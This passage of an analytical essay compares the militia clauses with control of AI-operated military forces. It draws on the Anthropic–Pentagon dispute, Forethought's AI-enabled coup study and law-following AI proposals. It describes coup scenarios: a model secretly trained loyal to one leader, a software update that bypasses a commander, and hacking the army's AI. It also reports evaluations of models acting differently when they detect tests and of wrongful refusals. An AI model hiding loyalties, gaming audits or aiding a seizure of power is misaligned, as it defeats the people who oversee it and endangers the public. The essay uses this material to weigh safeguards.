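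Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses. The department's best evidence for this is its negotiator Emil Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander can plan around a fixed rule, as he does around an aircraft that cannot fly in bad weather, but not around a phone call whose outcome he does not know. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a part in operational decisions.

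Anthropic's strongest argument is about reliability. A use can be lawful and still be beyond what a product can safely do, and the developer may know more than the customer about how its model fails. This argument holds even if a general has better judgment about war than the company does. On surveillance, however, Anthropic was objecting to gaps in the law as well as to Claude's limitations. That is closer to a political judgment, and the department had more reason to resent it.

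The free-speech group FIRE (2026) and its allies went further, arguing that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. If courts accepted this, the Constitution would give some protection to how a developer trains a model, as well as to the developer's public statements. That protection would not by itself require the government to buy the model.

Each side accepts that the other may refuse to do business with it. Thayer accepts that a company may "decline its business" with the government. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government can choose not to buy a model that fails to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawsuits are about what else the government may do, such as stopping other contractors from using Claude in their military work.

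### Other developers' terms

Usage policies are common among AI suppliers, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But several of Anthropic's competitors had already loosened theirs. Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018, and published principles ruling out AI for weapons. It dropped that commitment in 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in 2024. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Anthropic dispute as a return to the tensions over Maven.

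OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said at the time that the agreement allowed all lawful uses but ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, largely by referring to existing law and department policy, including Directive 3000.09. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff.

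Amodei was criticizing a competitor, but the wording of such a limit does matter. If a contract forbids only what department policy forbids, the department may be able to loosen the limit by rewriting its policy, unless the contract ties the limit to a specific version. Anthropic's two prohibitions would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to change them.

### Commanders and systems they did not build

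Whatever a contract permits, a commander decides whether to use a system in a particular operation. Directive 3000.09 requires those who authorize, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Those legal duties fall on people, so a commander cannot pass them to a machine.

It is harder to say what a commander should have known. An officer can be criminally responsible for soldiers' war crimes if he had reason to expect them and did nothing. An AI model cannot commit a crime, so his responsibility would depend on his own decision to use it. If a model passed the department's tests but then mistook a bus for a troop carrier, an officer who had no warning of this weakness may have done nothing criminal, and the engineers who trained the model had even less to do with the attack. If the developer had warned that the model was unreliable for choosing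 targets, officials who still used it for that would be much easier to blame.

American liability law already encourages suppliers to give such warnings. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts have yet to work out how this test applies to an AI model, whose behavior nobody can specify as precisely as the helicopter escape hatch at issue in *Boyle*.

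Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons, starting from his Ranger platoon's 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. He acknowledges in his title that people also shoot the wrong targets. But an officer can question a soldier about a mistake and correct him that day, while an officer using an AI model may have to wait for its developer to train a new one.

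The department is meanwhile bringing autonomous forces under more central direction. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered that a single manager oversee unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces in operations. The command was still being organized on 2 December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a memo about setting it up. It would be an obvious place to put AI-operated forces, meaning units in which AI systems carry out most of the work now done by soldiers and junior officers. Its commander would answer to the secretary, whose department also writes the rules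 on autonomous weapons.

### Congress and the states

Congress has mostly asked to be kept informed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that recent defense acts require the Defense Department to tell the armed services committees when it changes Directive 3000.09 and to report on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. In 2024 Congress also declared it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. These measures leave the department free to decide how much human judgment other weapons need.

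Some senators want firmer rules, and in July 2026 a Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The panel's approval does not bind the department. But if Congress enacted a limit, the secretary could not remove it by revising a directive, and a contract for "any lawful use" would not cover prohibited uses.

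Neither the directive nor the reporting laws give a state a say over AI in its Guard units. A governor commanding Guardsmen in Title 32 status could presumably tell them not to use a particular system, but could not make the developer retrain it.

The phrase "all lawful uses" also covers more uses by the Guard than by the army, because the Posse Comitatus Act does not bind Guardsmen under a governor's command. Those Guardsmen might therefore lawfully use an AI system to help police a protest when regular troops could not. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would have applied to both.

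### How this compares with the militia

The table compares the division of 1787 with the position of a developer such as Anthropic.

| Function | Militia under clause 16 | AI models in US forces, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Congress | The Defense Department for weapons; the developer for the model's general behavior |
| Training | The states, by Congress's rules | The developer, by its own specification; the department tests the result |
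| Selection | The states appoint the officers | The department chooses the models and suppliers |
| Command | Governors, or the president in federal service | The president, the secretary of defense and military commanders |
| Protection for the outside party | Two powers reserved in the Constitution | Contract terms, and the First Amendment against retaliation |

The two arrangements are most alike in training. A federal general in 1814 received militiamen whom state officers had drilled, and a commander today receives a model that a company has trained. Hegseth's complaint about a "veto" also resembles Madison's complaint about the New England governors in 1812. But Connecticut could send General Lusk new orders after he entered federal service, whereas Anthropic could not send new orders to a model it had delivered.

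The developer has more power than the states did in one respect, because it writes the specification it trains to. Its position is otherwise much weaker, because the department can replace it. The president could not fill officer posts in Connecticut's militia with more agreeable men from another state's, but the department had OpenAI's agreement within hours. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, said the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

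Hegseth also had a point when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the military may do. Governor Strong of Massachusetts had to face the state's voters after he refused to send militia in 1812. Americans who thought Anthropic's two limits were too strict or too loose had no vote on them and could only ask Congress to write its own limits.

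## Could the split be rebuilt for AI-operated forces?

In 2026 a company could influence how US forces used its AI only through its contract and its training of the model, and the Defense Department could drop the contract. A legislature could divide control of an AI-operated force by law, as the Constitution divided control of the militia. No published proposal appears to use the Militia Clauses as a model for this. Weaver's *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2022) is the closest, but it covers AI weapons under the Second Amendment, which concerns a right to bear arms rather than command of a force. The mapping in the table is therefore original analysis.

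| Militia function | Counterpart in an AI-operated force | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | The model specification and the rules on using force | Steuben's manual covered drill; a specification also covers when to refuse an order |
| Training | Building, testing and updating the model | A state drilled each company separately; a developer trains one model and copies it |
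| Appointing officers | Choosing the human commanders and issuing their credentials, the digital keys without which the systems accept no orders | The model does most of the junior officers' work, and nobody commissions it |
| Calling forth | Activating the force, under conditions set by law | Militiamen took days or weeks to assemble; machines could start within minutes |
| Removal | Revoking a commander's credentials, or replacing the model | Replacing the model changes every unit at once |

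Appointment is the hardest function to carry over to AI-operated forces. The states commissioned every militia officer, but an AI-operated brigade might have only a handful of people to appoint. Choosing the model would be more like choosing several hundred lieutenants and captains at once, so a body that picked only the human commander would have much less influence than the states had.

### Two ways to divide control

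In a two-way split, the Defense Department would write the rules and have the models trained to follow them, while an independent commission appointed the commanders and issued their credentials. This would be fairly easy to run, because when a model misread a rule, the department could correct the wording or the training without anyone else's approval.

That convenience also gives the department a great deal of power, because a written rule does not fix a model's conduct by itself. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an AI elevator controller that has to work out what its rules require when the government has ordered everyone to stay where they are. AI training has nothing like the appeals and other means courts use to keep interpretation consistent, so whoever trains the model decides much of what the rules mean.

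A three-way split would be closer to clause 16. The legislature would write the rules, one or more separate agencies would train models to follow them, and a commission would appoint the commanders. Under clause 16, though, each of the thirteen states both trained its own militia and appointed the officers. Separating training from appointment would require a plotter to win over more people, but it would also create more bodies that could quarrel. In both designs the president would activate the force under conditions set by the legislature and command it while it was active.

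The main reason to have a legislature write the rules is that nobody elected the companies that write them now. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) examines the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". But Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models, and told *Time* magazine that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it, so the comparison with a soldier may not apply to those models.

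Abiri wants public institutions to set such rules but leaves open what form those institutions should take. Abiri points to a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped with the company's own by roughly half. The difference shows that who writes the rules affects their content, but it does not show that a legislature would choose them well.

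### An order to close the legislature

Suppose a president faces a vote to remove him from office. He orders an AI-operated brigade to surround the legislature's building and keep the members out. He says some members are planning an insurrection, and his lawyers have written an opinion that the order is lawful.

Under a single chain of command, the executive writes the rules, controls the model's updates and chooses the commander. The secretary of defense or the commander could refuse the order, and so could the model, if its developer had trained it to. But the president could replace both officials with more willing ones, and the department could switch to a model whose specification puts the commander in chief first. Perhaps a few dozen officials and engineers would know about the order before the machines reached the building. If a brigade of soldiers were sent instead, several thousand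 people would know, and any of them could disobey, warn the legislature or call a reporter.

In the two-way split, the president would have to ask the commission to replace a commander who refused an order, so the commission would learn of the dispute at once. However, the department trains the model and controls its software, so it could send out an update that made the systems accept orders directly from the president's office. The commander's refusal would then have no effect. The Massachusetts justices exaggerated in 1812 when they called state appointment "nugatory" under a federal general, but the commission's power to appoint would be nugatory if the software could bypass its commander. The two-way split works only if someone other than the department controls the credential check, for example through separate hardware whose keys the commission keeps.

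In the three-way split, the legislature's rules would forbid any AI-operated force to obstruct a legislature, a court or an election. A president who wanted to use a force that way would need a commander willing to break the rule and a model that would obey, and these come from two different bodies. Either body could refuse on its own, and each would learn of the plot if he asked it for help. He would do better to win control of the legislature first and have it write an exception. The split would make the president's plot harder, but it would also allow the training agency to attempt one by building a model that obeyed the agency's director.

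| | Single chain | Two-way split | Three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse? | The secretary, the commander, and the model if trained to | The same, but the president cannot replace the commander alone | The commander and the model, each supplied by a body outside the president's control |
| Who would know beforehand? | A few officials and engineers | The commission too, if the president needs a new commander | The commission and the training agency, if he needs their help |
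| How could the president override a refusal? | Replace the people, then the model | Have the department update the software to bypass the commander | Win over both bodies, or have the legislature change the rule in advance |

A clever president would disguise the order, perhaps by reporting a bomb threat and telling the brigade to let nobody into the building until further notice. Each instruction would look lawful, and a model that saw only its orders and camera feeds might have no reason to object. A human captain would probably have heard about the vote. A model could follow the news too, but whoever runs its communications could cut off its access. The commander's judgment is therefore valuable even when the model follows its rules perfectly.

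Legislatures have also had to fear that nobody would send troops to defend them. *The First Calling Forth Clause* (2023) describes how, when a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the final authority to call out federal forces to defend Congress lay with President Trump, who had urged the crowd to march there. Some of his supporters had wanted him to send troops against Congress. Both splits help against an order to attack the legislature, but neither helps if the president does nothing. Extra bodies with a right to refuse could also slow a rescue. A legislature worried about this would need its own power to activate a small defensive force.

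### AI forces loyal to one leader

The worked example assumes that soldiers' reluctance is a real obstacle to a coup. The same assumption is central to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how a small group could use AI to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely had one, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A leader with an AI-operated force would not have to persuade any soldiers. He would not need the whole army either, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

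Forethought describes an open and a hidden way this could happen. In the open case, a government buys robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander in chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. As a result, the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations, even if nobody intended a coup when they were built.

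In the hidden case, the head of an AI company tells the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successor, and eventually the armed forces buy a model that passes their tests but is loyal to him. Researchers have already built simple models that hide a goal until they can act on it. It is much less certain that anyone could hide such a complicated loyalty from good auditors, because detection methods will improve too.

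To reduce these risks, Forethought recommends that military AI follow the law and refuse orders to break it. Armed forces should buy from several suppliers and keep a remote off-switch that does not depend on the model's judgment. No single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. One way to prevent this is to require several people to approve a large operation. Another is to divide the machines into small groups under many junior officers, so that a general can command most of the force only through other people.

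Spreading the machines among many officers would preserve the most from the militia system, because many people would each have to decide whether to obey. It would also lose some of the speed and manpower savings that make an AI-operated force attractive, so generals may resist it.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but answers that governments cannot change a supplier's terms on their own and that many would-be plotters act only when they see an easy opportunity. The point about opportunity is convincing, but the one about suppliers looks weaker after the Anthropic dispute, in which the department quickly turned to a competitor.

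Buying from several suppliers may also give less protection than it seems to. If they all use one AI project's models to design their weapons, a hidden loyalty in those models could spread to every product. To prevent this, the suppliers would have to rely on different AI projects, but Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink as costs rise. By contrast, the states were at least thirteen separate governments that nobody could merge.

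In another of Forethought's scenarios, a president and a few officials have sole access to the most advanced hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, the president breaks into the army's AI systems, disables some of them, uses the others to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature. He doesn't need a commander's credentials or the trainers' help to do this. Dividing legal authority over a force gives little protection against someone who can take it over without that authority. Either split would therefore need very strong computer security, and more than one body able to check that security.

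### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A rule that military AI must follow the law would be most useful if it held even against the president. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out legal ones. It calls an agent loyal only to its boss an "AI henchman". In one of its examples, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier given that order would have had a duty to disobey it, and good reason to fear prosecution for obeying.

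An AI agent does not fear punishment. Punishing the government afterwards is also difficult, because legal immunities protect it and its officials from many lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want no agent to be deployed until it reaches a minimum score in tests of law-following. They prefer the law to a company's list of values because elected legislatures make the law and courts can settle disputes about it. The three-way split depends on much the same reasoning.

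Deciding whose interpretation of the law counts is now harder than getting an AI to interpret it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that one OpenAI model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025. The president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, which they list as an unsolved problem. If a model must accept the opinion of the president's lawyers, it will help close the legislature when they say that is legal. If it may reject their opinion, its developers have given software a power that few officials have.

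A model could instead predict what a court would decide. But many legal questions about the executive never reach a court, and the method would give judges a new kind of power, since one judge's ruling could change the conduct of every agent in the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having panels of randomly chosen judges hear such cases. Forethought similarly warns that any committee whose interpretation all military AI must accept could itself stage a coup.

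A president's lawyers might also find a loophole, which would work if the model follows only the letter of the law. For the model to follow the spirit, someone has to train it to recognize what a law is for, which involves the kind of value judgment that law-following was supposed to avoid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists how to make AI systems obey both the letter and the spirit of the law among the field's open questions. The problem is serious for an agent that must obey thousands of laws, but it matters less for a short list of prohibitions whose purpose hardly anyone disputes, such as a ban on keeping elected members out of their own legislature.

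The law itself can also be unjust. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* asks whether AI systems should carry out unjust laws, and treats obedience to law as necessary but not sufficient. If a faction won a majority and passed oppressive laws, a law-following AI force would enforce them efficiently, while some human soldiers would hesitate.

Refusing too often is also dangerous in combat. The workshop's participants discussed an autonomous weapon that endangers the troops relying on it by wrongly refusing to attack a lawful target. The law of war often depends on judgments that are hard to write down, such as whether the military advantage of an attack justifies the likely harm to civilians. This is another reason to limit automatic refusal to a few clear cases and leave the rest to commanders. Some participants also feared that giving AI agents legal duties would shift blame away from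 the companies that built them. The proposal allows those companies to remain liable, which would reduce that danger.

### Would the militia's old problems return?

AI would remove most of the burden that made governments neglect militia training. An agency can copy one trained model to every unit, and no voter has to spend a day at muster. Governments would be more likely to neglect testing and revision. Congress kept Steuben's manual in force until 1820, when it was more than forty years old, and a model specification could become outdated in a year or two.

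Under the three-way split, a legislature could repeat the mistake of 1792 by writing rules but paying nobody to check compliance, leaving the trainers to report on themselves. The two-way split makes revision easier but gives outsiders even less chance to inspect. Either design would be safer if the force could not be activated until an independent inspector had approved the current model. Congress never had a comparable way to enforce its rules, because the president could legally call out even a badly drilled militia.

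Refusal to cooperate in wartime would be more dangerous than it was in 1812, when Connecticut's men were under a state general but still guarded the coast. If a training agency opposed a war, it could stop updating the models as the enemy learned to deceive them, and the force might soon be useless. The commission could also leave commanders' posts empty. The Heritage Foundation argues that the compromises of 1787 made the militia so dysfunctional that federal control of all military forces became entrenched. A split that failed during a war would probably lead to a similar takeover, and much faster.

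*Martin v. Mott* suggests a partial solution. The president could have the final word on whether a foreign attack justified activating the force, and the trainers and the commission could refuse only when he wanted to use it at home. Forethought tentatively suggests a similar rule, under which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens and only human troops could deal with an insurrection by people. Under that rule, Eisenhower could still have sent soldiers to Little Rock. But the rule requires a human army large enough to do this work, and governments may not want to pay for one once machines can do most of its other jobs.

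The states lost much of their control over the Guard's officers through federal money. According to War on the Rocks, the federal government can still press common requirements on state units by tying them to funds, equipment or assessments of readiness. An executive that funded the training agency and owned its data centers would have similar influence over the models. It could also force out a commander without the commission's consent by withdrawing his security clearance. Leider argues that Guard officers must fear whoever can remove them, and that argument would also apply to the commander.

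A legislature could protect both bodies with long-term funding and require the commission's agreement before anyone lost a post. This would make it harder to remove incompetent commanders, which is what Congress created the Guard's fitness boards to do. Removing a Guard officer takes a board and a decision by the president, but an administrator could revoke a digital credential in seconds, so the law would have to require a delay unless an enemy had stolen the commander's credentials.

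Replacing a model can be much slower than revoking a credential. Abiri cites press reports that in March 2026, after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, US Central Command was still relying on it for operations against Iran because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly. A force built around one model would depend on its trainer for some time, no matter how much of the money came from the government. This gives the trainer some protection, but it also prevents the government from quickly dropping a model it no longer trusts.

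### Why training matters more than appointment

Edmund Randolph's theory that appointment makes an officer loyal had some basis when the officer was a person with neighbors, a career and something to lose. A model may have no equivalent of that loyalty. If Ohio chose a model for its AI-operated units, the choice would not make the model loyal to Ohio. The model would behave as its training had shaped it, and Ohio would have influenced that behavior only if it had done or supervised the training.

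This reverses the importance of the two powers that clause 16 reserved to the states, appointing officers and training the militia. Hamilton relied on the appointment of officers, but in an AI-operated force the drill sergeant in Elbridge Gerry's complaint would be the greater concern. A sergeant in 1790 could teach a man to load a musket but could not decide whether he would fire it at his neighbors, whereas whoever trains a model may be able to make that decision for every copy of it.

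The two-way split is therefore weak even without the credential-check problem, because it leaves the more important power with the body that writes the rules. The three-way split gives training to a separate body, but if that body were a single agency, it would be the most dangerous institution in the system. Several agencies, each training models for part of the force, would be closer to the thirteen states each appointing their own officers. They would also restore some variety in how the force responds to orders. In 1814 General Lusk chose between two sets of orders, and another general might have chosen differently. Ten thousand copies of one model, given the same order and the same information, would probably all obey or all refuse.

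An update could also change the conduct of a whole AI-operated force in an afternoon without any visible sign, whereas a state needed months to retrain a regiment and its neighbors would have noticed. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each model after training and keeping copies of the fingerprint in several places, so that people can tell whether anyone has altered the model. In the three-way split, the legislature and the commission could each hold a copy, and the commanders' credentials could be set to work only with a model that matches it.

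During a war, though, the army might need to repair a flaw within hours, and an approval process that fast might not leave time for careful checking. A fingerprint also shows only that nobody has changed the model since training, so it would still match if the trainers had built in a hidden loyalty.

The split therefore depends on whether inspectors can tell how a model will behave in use. Militia inspectors had a simpler problem, because a company had no special reason to behave better on inspection day than its training allowed. An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test.

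Evaluations published in the fall of 2026 give reason for concern. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model attacked a real software project, even though it often said when asked separately that such an attack would be harmful, so a model can evidently state a rule correctly and still break it. Newer models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes it hard to know how much of the improvement would last in real use. A leading developer's own tests of a new model found more signs that it knew when it was being evaluated.

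These tests did not involve military models and do not show that any model has a hidden loyalty, but they weaken proposals that rely on a minimum score before deployment, including the one for law-following AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* similarly asks whether developers could game measures of legal compliance. Forethought proposes giving auditors the training data, the code and access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and having models from different projects monitor each other after deployment. Both ideas are easier to carry out when several bodies train models, because an auditor from one body would have the skill to examine another's work and little reason to protect it.

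Until such audits are reliable, it would be risky to make the model's training an AI-operated force's only protection against an unlawful order. A country could keep enough human officers that a president would still have to persuade many of them. A separate body would choose those officers, and the software would be unable to act without them. Such a force would be slower and more expensive than a fully automated one, and a rival might not accept the same limits.
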